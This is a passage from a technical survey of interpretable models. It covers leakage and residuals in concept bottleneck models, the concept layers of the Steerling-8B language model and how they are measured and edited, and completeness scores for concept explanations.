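A unit can also carry information that is useless for the task. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain that training requires each unit to predict its concept but does not stop it from encoding other things. In one test, the task was to identify the shape of a simple object in an artificial image. Knowing the values in an ordinary bottleneck model's concept layer removed about 21% of the uncertainty about the object's orientation, which was neither a named concept nor relevant to the answer.

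Concept scores for bird photos can carry information about the species as a whole. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) built a network that computes each concept score from a small patch of the photo. A separate classifier identified the species from these scores with 43% accuracy, compared with 72% from the usual network's scores, so much of the information in the usual scores came from larger parts of the photo. Even in the restricted network, scores for the body, wings and tail often relied on patches showing the head. If a person looks at the wing and corrects such a wing score, they change a number that f uses as evidence of the species.

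### Residuals

Designers can also add a residual to carry the missing information. A residual is a set of extra units that training does not tie to any concept, and f receives it along with the named concepts. Some language models with named concepts also use residuals. In the example, one extra unit z is enough if it equals 1 when U is present and 0 otherwise. The model answers yes when A and z are both 1, and it is always right. If it misreads A, a person can correct the mistake without changing z.

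With a residual, the model of Kalampalikis and colleagues scored 92% on the clothing task, almost matching the unrestricted network. It has one residual unit for each kind of clothing. As one would hope, the units for T-shirts and shirts, which the concepts cannot separate, varied a lot from image to image, while those for trousers and dresses, which the concepts identify completely, stayed nearly constant.

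Nothing guarantees this division of labor. In the example, z could store the finished answer instead of storing U. The model would be just as accurate, but f could then give A no weight, so correcting A would not change the model's answer.

### Bird images with 22 of 112 concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga measured how much a residual adds on the bird photos that Koh and colleagues used. The experiment kept seven of the 28 attribute groups, chosen at random, which left 22 of the 112 concepts. A non-leaky model, in which f trained on the true concept labels, identified the species correctly 47.61% of the time. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units reached 73.31%.

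The two models predicted the named concepts almost equally well. Given one photo with a concept and one without it, the non-leaky model scored the photo with the concept higher 93.90% of the time, and the model with the residual did so 93.65% of the time. Someone who looked only at concept accuracy would not notice that one of them had 500 extra units.

Much of the 26-point gap may come from concepts the model predicted wrongly rather than from the 90 missing concepts. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on the birds and on photos of 50 kinds of animals, keeping 9 of 85 concepts for the animals. They also trained a simple classifier on the true concept values. Its accuracy is a rough ceiling for any model that uses only what those concepts mean.

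| Model | Birds, 22 of 112 concepts | Animals, 9 of 85 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier given the true concept values | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Named concepts only | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Named concepts and 20 residual units | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Unrestricted network | 64.8% | 92.5% |

On the animals, the residual model beats the ceiling by almost 16 points, so it must use information that the nine concepts leave out. On the birds, it stays well below the ceiling, which is about 85%, the share of photos that the true values of the 22 concepts would be enough to identify. The model with named concepts only falls far short of that because it gets some of the values wrong, and with 200 species, one wrong value can easily point to a different bird. A residual can make up for such mistakes by supplying other evidence of the species. Accuracy rose above 90% when Marcou and colleagues corrected all 22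 concepts, so the residual also carried some information that the concepts leave out.

The ceiling also depends on which labels are treated as true. In the standard version of the bird data, all photos of a species share the same concept labels, even if a photo shows only the bird's head. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels matched the original annotations of individual photos only about 82% of the time. The best classifier they trained on the individual annotations identified just 37.5% of the birds. The full set of 112 concepts is complete under the shared labels, since every species has its own combination, but it seems far from complete under the individual ones, although annotator errors explain part of the difference.

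### Benign leakage

Since concept sets are usually incomplete and people will not accept a large loss of accuracy, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that models need some route for the missing information. The aim should be to control that route. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a well-controlled route benign leakage, a term that also covers information in a residual, and sets two conditions for it. With a single named concept A, they are

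I(Y; R | A) ≈ I(Y; X | A) (sufficiency)

I(Y; Â | R) ≈ I(Y; A) (localization)

Here R is the residual and Â is the part of the layer that a person changes when correcting A. Sufficiency requires R to contain everything relevant to the answer that the named concept lacks. Localization requires the concept's own contribution to be in Â, where a correction can change it. With several concepts, localization applies to each one, given the others.

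If R stores U, it supplies the missing 0.5 bit, so sufficiency holds. Sufficiency also holds if R stores the finished answer, but localization then fails, because Â adds nothing to what R contains when it should add 0.31 bits. Localization therefore rules out the residual that makes corrections useless. Taken literally, though, it also fails when R stores U. A provides 0.31 bits about the answer on its own but 0.5 bits once U is known, because neither property alone is enough for a yes. The formula suits concepts that contribute to the answer separately better than concepts that matter in combination.

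To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective:

L_int = average of L( f(c, z), y )

L is the usual error on the answer, c holds the true values of all the named concepts, z is the residual that the network computed from the photo, and y is the right answer. The model thus practices answering after a person has corrected every concept. If corrections leave the residual untouched and f is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is

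H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training cannot change H(Y | C), so it can lower this loss only by putting more of the missing information into the residual. In the example, the loss is 0.5 bit when the residual is empty and zero when it stores U.

A residual that stores the finished answer also brings the loss to zero, so L_int alone does not ensure localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that networks will tend to localize anyway, because they favor simple solutions. Training already supplies the true value of A, and a residual that stores the answer would have to compute A again.

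The experiments support this, at least for the models tested. The bird model with 500 unnamed units improved a great deal from corrections when trained with L_int, but hardly at all without it. In a more extreme test, Espinosa Zarlenga set 22 units of an ordinary network to the true concept values while training on L_int. No term in the objective required these units to predict the concepts, yet they learned to do so moderately well, ranking a photo with the concept above one without it 81% of the time.

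The loss cannot fix the model that outputs 0.90 and 0.99, because setting A to 1 erases the information about U and the model has nowhere else to store it. Benign leakage needs a place that corrections do not overwrite, such as a residual or a concept unit made up of many numbers.

### The case against leakage

Almudévar and colleagues want each unit to encode only its concept, so they add a penalty that makes the unit's value predictable from the true concept alone. In the example, this would push 0.90 and 0.99 together and bring accuracy back to 75%. On their artificial images, the strictest version cut accuracy from 100% to 30%, although the model still predicted every named concept correctly. On birds, where the named concepts are more informative, accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 73.5%.

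They argue that this loss should not count against the method, because it shows that the model relies less on unnamed information. They also found that correcting several concepts could increase an ordinary bottleneck model's errors, while their own models generally benefited more from corrections.

Others object that leakage spoils explanations, because a person reading the concept scores can no longer reconstruct how the model reached its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete set of concepts, whether it leaks or not. An incomplete set can't fully explain the right answer, but it can fully explain the answer a strict model gives. A strict model that sees only A may be wrong a quarter of the time, but anyone who knows A and the rule in f can work out what it will answer. The leaky model is more accurate, but its answers no longer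 follow from A.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the weights that f gives to each unit. For a given species, the model trained with L_int and 500 unnamed units shared an average of 4.31 of its five most heavily weighted units with the non-leaky model. A model with 500 unnamed units but no L_int shared only 2.01, while two non-leaky models from different training runs shared 4.45 with each other. L_int therefore makes the model use the named concepts more like the non-leaky model does. But the comparison covers only the largest weights, and hundreds of small ones can add up to more than five large ones. The unnamed units are the most likely source of the extra 26 points of accuracy.

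Leaked information may also include shortcuts, which are cues that correlate with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this concern but considers it a problem with neural networks in general.

### Corrections that make the answer worse

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026) proves that sufficiency and localization do not guarantee that corrections are safe. The proof relies on a residual that stores the missing concept in a scrambled form.

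In the example, this residual would be 0 if the model's reading of A matches U and 1 if the two differ. f can recover U from the residual and the reading of A, so the model is always right when it reads A correctly. Suppose a photo has A but not U, and the model reads A as absent. The reading matches U, so the residual is 0, and the model answers no, which is correct despite the misreading. If a person then corrects A to present, the residual stays 0, so f treats U as present too, and the model's answer changes to yes, which is wrong.

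The table compares this residual with the two from before, on photos where the model misreads A.

| What the residual stores | Wrong answers before correcting A | Wrong answers after correcting A |
|---|---|---|
| U | 50% | 0% |
| The finished answer | 50% | 50% |
| Whether the reading of A differs from U | 50% | 50% |

With the scrambled residual, corrections fix a quarter of these answers and break another quarter. Verghese and colleagues increase the damage by having the model predict a number, Y = C + bU, where C is the named concept. Before the correction, a misread C puts the prediction off by 1. Afterwards, C is right but U is wrong, so the prediction is off by b. If the model misreads C with probability p, correction raises the average squared error from p to b²p, or from 0.01 to 1 when p = 0.01 and b = 10. Localization holds exactly in this case, and the residual is only 0.08 bits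 short of sufficiency.

The proof shows that the two conditions are too weak, but it doesn't show that trained models behave this way. Corrections in the proof make the errors larger but don't increase the number of wrong predictions. L_int would also discourage the scrambled residual, since a residual that stored U directly would leave no error after a correction.

Verghese and colleagues drew up 80 sets of 50 concepts for the bird photos and trained models with residuals on each set. They then corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders, and tracked the average error on the answer. In models trained without L_int, correcting all 50 concepts raised the error by 0.0198 on average. In models trained with L_int, it lowered the error by 0.0019.

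But a person who uses such a model will rarely check all 50 concepts. With L_int alone, 91.2% of the orders passed through at least one stage where the error was higher than before any correction. The researchers therefore added another loss, which penalizes any single correction that raises the error:

L_mono = average of max( 0, error after the correction − error before it )

This cut the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and left the models' accuracy at about 78%.

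The 91.2% figure measures only how common harm is, since an order counts as harmful even if the error rises slightly at one of its many stages. With L_int alone, the worst stage raised the error by 0.0054 on average, about a quarter of the harm from correcting everything in the models without L_int. Adding L_mono reduced this to 0.0004. But these are averages over many photos, and a small average can include a few answers that became much worse. Harm was also greater for concept sets that left out more task-relevant information, which are the sets that most need a residual.

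Marcou and colleagues try to solve the problem by letting the residual change when a person corrects a concept. Their model treats the concept scores and residual values as jointly Gaussian, with variances and covariances that it computes for each photo. If s is the predicted score of a concept and s′ the corrected one, the expected value of a residual unit z changes by

(covariance of s and z / variance of s) × (s′ − s)

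In principle, this could repair the scrambled residual. On a photo without U, the residual equals the reading of A, so the two vary together. Correcting A upwards would raise the residual too, and f would again recover U correctly. In practice, the model still needed L_int to respond well to corrections. With 500 residual units, it responded strongly with L_int, but corrections hardly changed its accuracy without it. Marcou and colleagues also warn that the covariances within a single photo may be too small to move the residual much.

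### What an unnamed residual costs a reader

Suppose the residual stores exactly U. A person inspecting the model finds A = 1, z = 1 and the answer yes for one photo, and A = 1, z = 0 and the answer no for another. A is the only concept they understand, and it has the same value for both photos, so it can't explain why the answers differ. They can correct A but not z, because nobody knows how to tell from the photo what z should be. For the same reason, they have no way to notice if the network gets U wrong.

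Successful corrections therefore don't show that a person understands the model's answers. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, point out that a model can respond well to corrections while its residual holds much of the information about the task. They propose measuring how often the prediction stays the same when the residual no longer depends on the input. In the example, this score is 75%, because photos without A always get a no and photos with A keep their answer half the time. The score is this high even though the answer depends entirely on the residual whenever A is present, which is the only time the answer is in doubt.

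Models that Debot and Marra trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task where the named concepts were sufficient. Some of this dependence on the residual is easy to remove. In a model that predicted whether a face looks young, many of the largest weights belonged to unnamed units. A penalty on using the residual moved most of the weight to named concepts such as gray hair, and accuracy dropped only from 84.94% to 84.75%. No penalty can do the same when the task needs a concept missing from the list. Without its residual, the model in the example drops back to 75%.

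A heavily used residual is only weak evidence that the model has a concept people lack. If f is a simple weighted sum, it cannot compute whether exactly one of two named concepts is present, so the residual may supply that information even though both concepts are named. Marcou and colleagues looked at how residual units vary with the named concepts on two animal photos and found different patterns for different units, but they left the question of what the units encode to future work.

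In the bird and animal experiments, the researchers created the gap by deleting concepts that people already had. They could therefore use the labels for a deleted concept to train a probe and test whether the residual had picked it up. A machine-only concept has no such labels. A person may be able to show that an answer depended on the residual, but they still wouldn't know whether the residual contains a useful new concept or a shortcut such as a watermark.

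## Language models with named, discovered and leftover parts

A language model has to handle any subject people write about, so nobody can list in advance every concept it will need. Steerling-8B, a language model that the startup Guide Labs released in February 2026, combines a very long list of named concepts with two channels for whatever the list leaves out.

The model has about 8 billion parameters and writes by filling in blanks. During training, Guide Labs hid some of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage, and the model had to predict them. For each blank, 32 ordinary layers compute a list of 4,096 numbers, h. Most language models turn such a list directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

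h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ comes from 33,732 named concepts, û comes from 101,196 concepts that the model discovered during training, and ε is the residual. Each concept has an embedding, which is a fixed list of 4,096 numbers, and a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the text. k̂ is the sum of the named concepts' embeddings, each multiplied by its value, and û is the same sum for the discovered concepts.

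### The concept library

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how Guide Labs built its library of named concepts. Guide Labs cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and used a language model, Mistral Small, to tag each passage with its subject, purpose, tone and similar features. An algorithm grouped the resulting 14 million different tags into 80,000 clusters, and Guide Labs discarded about 17,000 that Mistral Small had rated incoherent. Mistral Small then gave each remaining cluster a name and a one-sentence description. After Guide Labs merged near-duplicates and added 126 labels from fixed lists, mostly for tone, the library contained 33,732 concepts.

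Guide Labs trained a smaller model on 2.3 million of the tagged passages and used it to label more than a trillion tokens of training text. Mistral Small then rated the relevance of these labels on new passages at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

People designed the procedure, but a language model chose most of the names. To check the names, Guide Labs showed annotators lists of words typical of passages with a given concept. Across 100 concepts, annotators rated the words as forming a recognizable idea in 55% of responses and as noise in 17%. They then compared possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people averaged 3.50. These results suggest the names are reasonable, though the sample is tiny compared with the library.

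Every entry began as a phrase that Mistral Small used to describe a passage, so the procedure can't add a machine-only concept to the library.

### The four training losses

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B to minimize a weighted sum of four losses. The language modeling loss measures how badly the model predicts the hidden tokens.

The concept loss compares the values of the named concepts with the labels. A label covers a whole passage without specifying which token expresses the concept, so the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once:

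P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where pₜ is the concept's value at token t. If a passage has three tokens and the values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, P is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93. One confident token is enough.

The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to rebuild the part of h that the labels don't account for. It subtracts from h what the named concepts would contribute if their values matched the labels exactly, then penalizes the squared distance between û and the remainder.

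The independence loss discourages the discovered concepts from duplicating information in the named ones by penalizing covariance between the numbers in k̂ and those in û. Covariance measures only linear relationships, and the penalty also falls if the numbers in either k̂ or û simply get smaller.

To limit leakage, Guide Labs fed the true labels into the sum early in training in place of the model's own concept values, and phased this out by the end. It also blanked out some of the residual ε at random so that the model could not rely on it too heavily.

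### Splitting a score

The score of a token y is the product of h with a list of output weights for that token, W_y. Because h is a sum, the score is one too:

h · W_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

Suppose h is (4, 2) and the model is filling the blank in "She took her savings to the ___". A named concept for banking has a value of 0.5 and the embedding (0, 2), so k̂ is (0, 1). If û is (4, 0), the remaining (0, 1) is the residual. The output weights are (2, 1) for "bank" and (2, 0) for "beach".

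| Part | Score for "bank" | Score for "beach" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Discovered concepts | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Residual | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The split is exact, as Guide Labs emphasizes, but only because the residual is defined as h − k̂ − û. The three parts would add up to h even if the concepts were random. Whether the split is informative depends on the size of the parts and on what the concepts mean.

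Guide Labs measures size with a figure it calls concept contribution:

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

For "bank" this is 9/10, or 0.9. The named concepts alone account for 0.1.

The last column of the table shows another limit of this measure. A language model's choice between tokens depends on the differences in their scores. The discovered concepts add 8 points to both words, so they don't affect the choice, which depends equally on the named concept and the residual. Without the residual, the model would favor "bank" by a factor of 2.7 (e¹) instead of 7.4 (e²). A real model's discovered concepts surely affect its choices, but concept contribution can't show how much.

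### Results and scaling trends

Guide Labs also trained a series of smaller models with the same design and fitted a curve to each of four measures:

m(C) = e ± A·C^(−β)

C is the amount of training computation, e is the limit the measure approaches, and A and β determine how fast it gets there. The company then extended the curves to Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of the smaller runs.

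| Measure | Predicted | Measured | Share of variation the curve explains (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (maximum 1) | 0.919 | 0.876 | 0.52 |
| Alignment of named concepts with their labels (maximum 5) | 3.87 | 3.77 | 0.64 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.19 | 1.55 | 0.73 |
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.65 |

To measure alignment, Guide Labs looked up the tokens that each named concept's embedding promotes most. Mistral Small then rated from 1 to 5 how well these tokens fit the concept's name and description. A rating of 4 means most of the tokens fit. No training loss directly targets this fit, so the result is some evidence that the embeddings mean what their names suggest. But Mistral Small also wrote the tags and names.

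All four measures improved with more computation, and Guide Labs concludes that its models become easier to understand as they scale. The evidence is stronger for improvement over the range tested than for continued improvement beyond it. For concept contribution, the fitted limit is 1, but the lower end of the 90% interval is 0.856, below what Steerling-8B has already achieved. For alignment, the fitted limit is only 3.92.

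Design choices also affected these measures as much as scale did. In tests on models with about 1.5 billion parameters, alignment reached about 3.7 when Guide Labs kept feeding in true labels half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when it phased them out early. The better of these small models nearly matched Steerling-8B. In earlier experiments, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) found in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that models of three sizes detected named concepts about equally well.

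Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, and most generate text differently from Steerling-8B, so the gap does not isolate the concept layer's effect on scores.

Guide Labs trained its smaller models both with and without the layer, which allows a cleaner comparison. It reports that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that does not grow with scale. However, the library is the same size in every model, making up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B, so part of the apparent catching up comes from the smallest models' oversized concept layer.

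### How much passes through human names

Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), states that "over 84%" of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module. This module includes the named concepts and also 101,196 discovered concepts, which are trained to capture everything the labels miss. A high figure therefore mainly shows that the named and discovered concepts together rebuild most of h. It doesn't measure the share that people can follow by name, because it could stay high even if the named concepts contributed almost nothing.

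Guide Labs reports named and discovered concepts as one combined figure. The only separate estimate is in *Can You See What's Inside?* (Morishige, 2026), by an engineer at the Japanese IT company Classmethod. Morishige ran the released model on the sentence "Python is a popular programming language" and found that named concepts accounted for 7–18% at each token, with discovered concepts making up most of the rest. The test covered only one short sentence, and Morishige barely explains the calculation, which may differ from Guide Labs' formula. But if the figure is roughly typical, most of what the model uses to choose a word has no name in the library.

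Some of the named concepts in this test made immediate sense. At the word "popular", the strongest concept, with a value of 0.98, promoted "popular" and "famous". At "Python", the strongest concept promoted terms for data types in computer code, which is related to Python but isn't the concept most people would name.

### Removing the residual and adding discovered concepts

Guide Labs tested whether a model could manage without the residual by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose output could depend only on k̂ and û. Concept contribution rose to 1, as it must when nothing else is in the sum, but the model was clearly worse at predicting hidden tokens throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a passage, its score leveled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the model with a residual and 25% for guessing. Removing the residual therefore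 eliminated almost half of the model's advantage over guessing, and Guide Labs kept the residual.

Two other results look more favorable. According to Guide Labs, removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. An earlier design by Ismail and colleagues had no residual in the sum, and their models scored nearly as well as ordinary ones. The residual may matter more while a model is learning than afterwards. Benchmarks that offer only a few fixed answers can also miss a loss of information that would show up when the model has to choose among 100,000 tokens.

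Guide Labs also tried raising the number of discovered concepts from three to five times the number of named ones, and found no measurable gain. This is only limited evidence that about 100,000 are enough, because Guide Labs saves memory by building the embeddings of all the discovered concepts from the same 256 directions. Adding more concepts gives the model new combinations of those directions, but û can still vary along only 256 of them, while h in Steerling-8B has 4,096 numbers.

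This compression probably explains part of the need for a residual, since anything in h outside those directions must pass through the named concepts or into ε. When Guide Labs gave each discovered concept its own unrestricted embedding in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, concept contribution rose from about 0.80 to 0.90, higher than in Steerling-8B, while accuracy did not change. The same information had moved from the residual to the discovered concepts, so the measure rose even though no more of the model could be understood by name.

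### Outside criticism and tests of editing

A critical forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, likens the design to an ordinary model with a sparse autoencoder placed just before the output. Its author also objects to training a model on the same labels that people will use to inspect it, because the model could learn to look interpretable while the concepts have no effect on its decisions.

The comparison is fair for the discovered concepts, which are learned mainly by reconstructing h. The arithmetic partly addresses the worry about named concepts, because changing a concept's value while holding the other parts fixed does change the scores. But the concept layer comes after 32 ordinary layers, which may already have determined the next word. In that case, the named concepts would describe the choice more than explain how the model made it. Guide Labs says it does not claim the whole model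 is understandable.

Guide Labs tested whether the embeddings can control what the model writes. It added the embeddings of 72 random concepts to the model's activations, starting at an earlier layer, and used Mistral Small to score the resulting text. Before the final stage of training, this raised the score for the concept's presence from 0.03 to 1.07 on a scale from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt gave a score of 0.91, but the text was much more fluent, scoring 1.59 for quality compared with 0.97 when the embeddings were added. The final stage included training on such edits, and it raised the scores with added embeddings to 1.25 for presence and 1.06 for quality. Adding the embeddings therefore has roughly the intended effect but somewhat lowers the quality of the text.

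An independent evaluation had a worse result. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling-8B 400 short descriptions of patients and tested whether it recognized those who needed urgent care. It caught 47 of the 132 urgent cases written by a physician and missed the other 85. The researchers then picked the 20 concepts most associated with each type of emergency and set their values by hand. Their best setting corrected 17 of the misses but made 25 of the correct answers wrong. Editing random concepts corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, so choosing relevant concepts gave no advantage.

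This is a poor result for a method meant to correct mistakes, but the model could barely tell urgent cases from harmless ones to begin with. Over all 400 cases, it flagged 35% of the urgent ones and 30% of the harmless ones. A model that flagged 36% of the urgent cases at random would, on a second try, correct 36% of its misses and spoil 64% of its correct answers. The random edits corrected 31% and spoiled 62%, so they may have done little more than make the model guess again. The version of Steerling-8B available at the time also completed text instead of following instructions. Only 8% of the concepts in its library are medical, although Basu and colleagues describe the library as medical. Editing named concepts did not rescue a model that was bad at the task, and the experiment did not test whether it would help a competent one.

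### The discovered concepts

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) opens with the question of where in AlphaGo the insight behind move 37 might lie. The concepts it presents are much more ordinary. One promotes British spellings, another covers words for "you" in six languages, and others respond to typing errors, numbers written as words, and broken Unicode (the garbled characters that appear when software misreads a text file).

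People already have all of these concepts. They were probably missing from the library because Mistral Small tagged passages by topic, purpose and tone, which gave it little reason to mention spelling or damaged characters. Even a list of more than 33,000 names can omit simple things a language model needs.

The way Guide Labs finds such examples also favors familiar ideas. The company looks up the tokens that a discovered concept promotes most and names the concept if those tokens share a recognizable theme. The method can't distinguish a concept that people lack from a useless one, because both would probably produce a list with no obvious theme.

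Guide Labs also scored all the concepts for coherence, using measures computed from the model's representations. Discovered concepts mostly scored 0.20–0.30 and named ones 0.35–0.45, with considerable overlap. A language model rated both groups about equally crisp, at 7 to 8 out of 10. The discovered concepts' lower coherence might come from their lack of labels, as Guide Labs suggests, or from some of them mixing several ideas. It is not evidence that the model has discovered something new.

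Steerling-8B is a weak place to look for superhuman concepts because it solves only 44% of the grade-school math problems in one standard benchmark and 8.5% of the short programming tasks in another. Any machine-only concepts it has may concern statistical patterns in text. Researchers could start looking for them among the discovered concepts whose top tokens make no sense to people. If removing one of these consistently made the model's predictions worse on new text, the concept would at least be helping the model predict text, and researchers could then try to find out what it represents.

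## What completeness scores measure and what they miss

Completeness scores are meant to measure how well a model would do its job if it had only a given set of concepts. They compare the model's accuracy with the accuracy it could still reach from those concepts. Guide Labs' concept contribution instead measures how much of a token's score passes through Steerling-8B's concept layer.

### The score for concept vectors

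Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, defined a completeness score for a trained network. They split the network at one of its layers. The first part turns an input into activations, and the second part, h, turns the activations into an answer. Each input has a concept score for every concept vector in that layer.

The researchers then keep only the concept scores. A small network g turns them back into a full list of activations, which goes into h as usual. They train g so that h gives the right answer as often as possible. If a_C is the accuracy they reach this way, a_M the accuracy of the original network and a_R the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness score is

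η = (a_C − a_R) / (a_M − a_R)

The score is 0 if the concepts are no better than guessing and 1 if they recover all of the network's accuracy.

Yeh and colleagues searched for a small set of vectors with high completeness in a network that sorts movie reviews into positive and negative with 90% accuracy. They found four that together scored 0.97. Since guessing is right half the time, the four vectors alone give an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4, or about 89%.

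Two models can be equally accurate and still give different answers. The original network is wrong on about 10% of reviews and the version with four concepts on about 11%. If they never failed on the same review, they would disagree on about 21% of reviews. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using the model's own answers in place of the correct ones. This is also more practical for superhuman models, because people may not know the correct answers.

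### Nine concepts out of ten

A set can contain most of a model's concepts and still have a completeness score of 0, so the score does not measure the share of concepts the set contains. Yeh and colleagues give an example in which an input has m properties, each present half the time and independently of the others, and the answer is yes if an odd number of them are present (the XOR function). Someone who knows all m properties is always right, so the full set scores 1. If one property is unknown, they can only guess, because that property decides whether the total is odd or even. With ten properties, a set of nine therefore scores 0, the same as an empty set.

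Yeh and colleagues also propose a way to divide the score among the concepts, which they call ConceptSHAP. It adds the concepts one at a time and credits each with the increase in η when it joins, averaged over every possible order. For concept i, this average is

sᵢ = Σ [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S and i) − η(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other concepts and |S| is the number of concepts in S. The formula is the Shapley value from game theory. It is the only rule that meets four conditions, one of which is that the credits add up to the total score.

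ConceptSHAP can give important concepts zero credit when the set of concepts is incomplete. In the XOR example, η jumps from 0 to 1 when the last concept is added. Each concept comes last in one out of every m orders, so each gets a credit of 1/m. But if one concept is missing from the set, η never rises and all the others get zero, even though the model uses every one of them.

For the movie reviews, the credits were 0.280 and 0.306 for two negative concepts and 0.174 and 0.141 for two positive ones. They add up to 0.90 instead of 0.97, so they are presumably estimates. To check that the concepts affect the network, the researchers also added five short passages typical of the first negative concept to the end of each review. This cut the network's average rating from 0.516 to 0.103 on a scale from 0 to 1.

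### One concept set, several scores

The score also depends on what one counts as knowing nothing. In the earlier example, where a yes requires both the named property A and the unnamed property U, knowing only A allows an accuracy of 75% instead of 100%. With random guessing as the baseline, the completeness of A is

(0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

However, always answering no is as accurate as knowing A, so the score against that baseline is 0. If we count bits instead, A removes 0.31 of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the answer, or 38%. These figures all describe the same concept and task, so a completeness score means little without its baseline.

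The leaky model, which encodes U in small differences between its values for A, gives a fourth figure. If g receives these values, it can recover every answer, so the score is 1. The concept scores that Yeh and colleagues use are also continuous, so they can carry extra information in the same way.

Feng and colleagues show that completeness measures whether a concept is sufficient for predicting a model's answers. They contrast it with TCAV, an older method that measures how much a model's output changes with a small change along a concept vector. Under certain assumptions, TCAV approximately measures whether the concept is necessary. Every photo that gets a yes has A, so A is necessary, but only half the photos with A get a yes. A researcher who measured only necessity would give A the highest possible rating and have no reason to suspect that U exists.

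### Completeness in economics

Economists have a similar measure for theories of human behavior. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define it as

(E_naive − E_theory) / (E_naive − E_best)

where E_theory is a theory's average prediction error, E_naive is the error of a crude baseline, and E_best is the lowest error that anyone could reach with the same input variables.

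In one application, Fudenberg and colleagues used data from students who had stated how much guaranteed money they would accept in place of a lottery. The data covered 179 students and 50 different lotteries, and the input variables were the two prizes and their probabilities. The researchers estimated E_best with a lookup table, which predicts a student's answer by averaging the answers that other students gave to the same lottery.

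| Prediction | Error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout of the lottery (baseline) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory, which accounts for how people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, still has a large error. But its completeness is 95%, because most of that error comes from students giving different answers to the same lottery. No theory based only on prizes and probabilities could do much better, so economists who want better predictions would need new variables, such as information about each student. But the best theory tested for predicting how people make up random sequences of coin flips was only 24% complete, which means the existing variables still contain patterns that no theory has captured.

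This score differs from the score for concepts mainly in its upper limit. Fudenberg and colleagues compare a theory with the best prediction from the variables it already has, so a theory can be 100% complete and still miss an important concept that depends on something nobody measured. Yeh and colleagues compare a set of concepts with a model that receives the whole input, so leaving out a concept the model uses can lower the score.

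The economic version is also useful for studying concepts because it separates two gaps. The first is between the predictions researchers currently get from the named concepts and the best predictions those concepts allow. The second is between those best predictions and the full model's. Only closing the second gap requires new information. A lookup table can measure the first gap when there are few combinations of concepts and many examples of each. It would not work on whole chess positions, because most positions after the opening occur only once.

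### Similar scores with different causes

The bird experiment by Espinosa Zarlenga can serve as an illustration. The 22 named concepts alone gave an accuracy of 47.61%, compared with 73.31% for the model with extra unnamed units. Guessing among 200 species is right 0.5% of the time. If the larger model stands in for an unrestricted network, the completeness of the 22 concepts is

(47.61 − 0.5) / (73.31 − 0.5) ≈ 0.65

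This only borrows the formula, since the researchers trained the two models separately and did not rebuild the activations of one from its concepts.

Applying the same formula to the accuracies that Marcou and colleagues report shows that we can learn little from a completeness score about its cause. The first row of the table gives the scores for their models with named concepts only, and the second gives the score for their simple classifier with the true concept values. Both rows use the accuracy of their unrestricted network as the upper limit.

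| Source of the concept values | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's predictions | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| The true labels | 1.31 | 0.82 |

The scores from predicted values are nearly the same. With the true labels, the shortfall disappears for the birds, whose concepts the model had often predicted wrongly. The birds' score exceeds 1 because the labels contain information about the species that the unrestricted network fails to extract from the photos. For the animals, about two thirds of the shortfall remains, reflecting missing information or the simplicity of the classifier.

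### Two leakage scores

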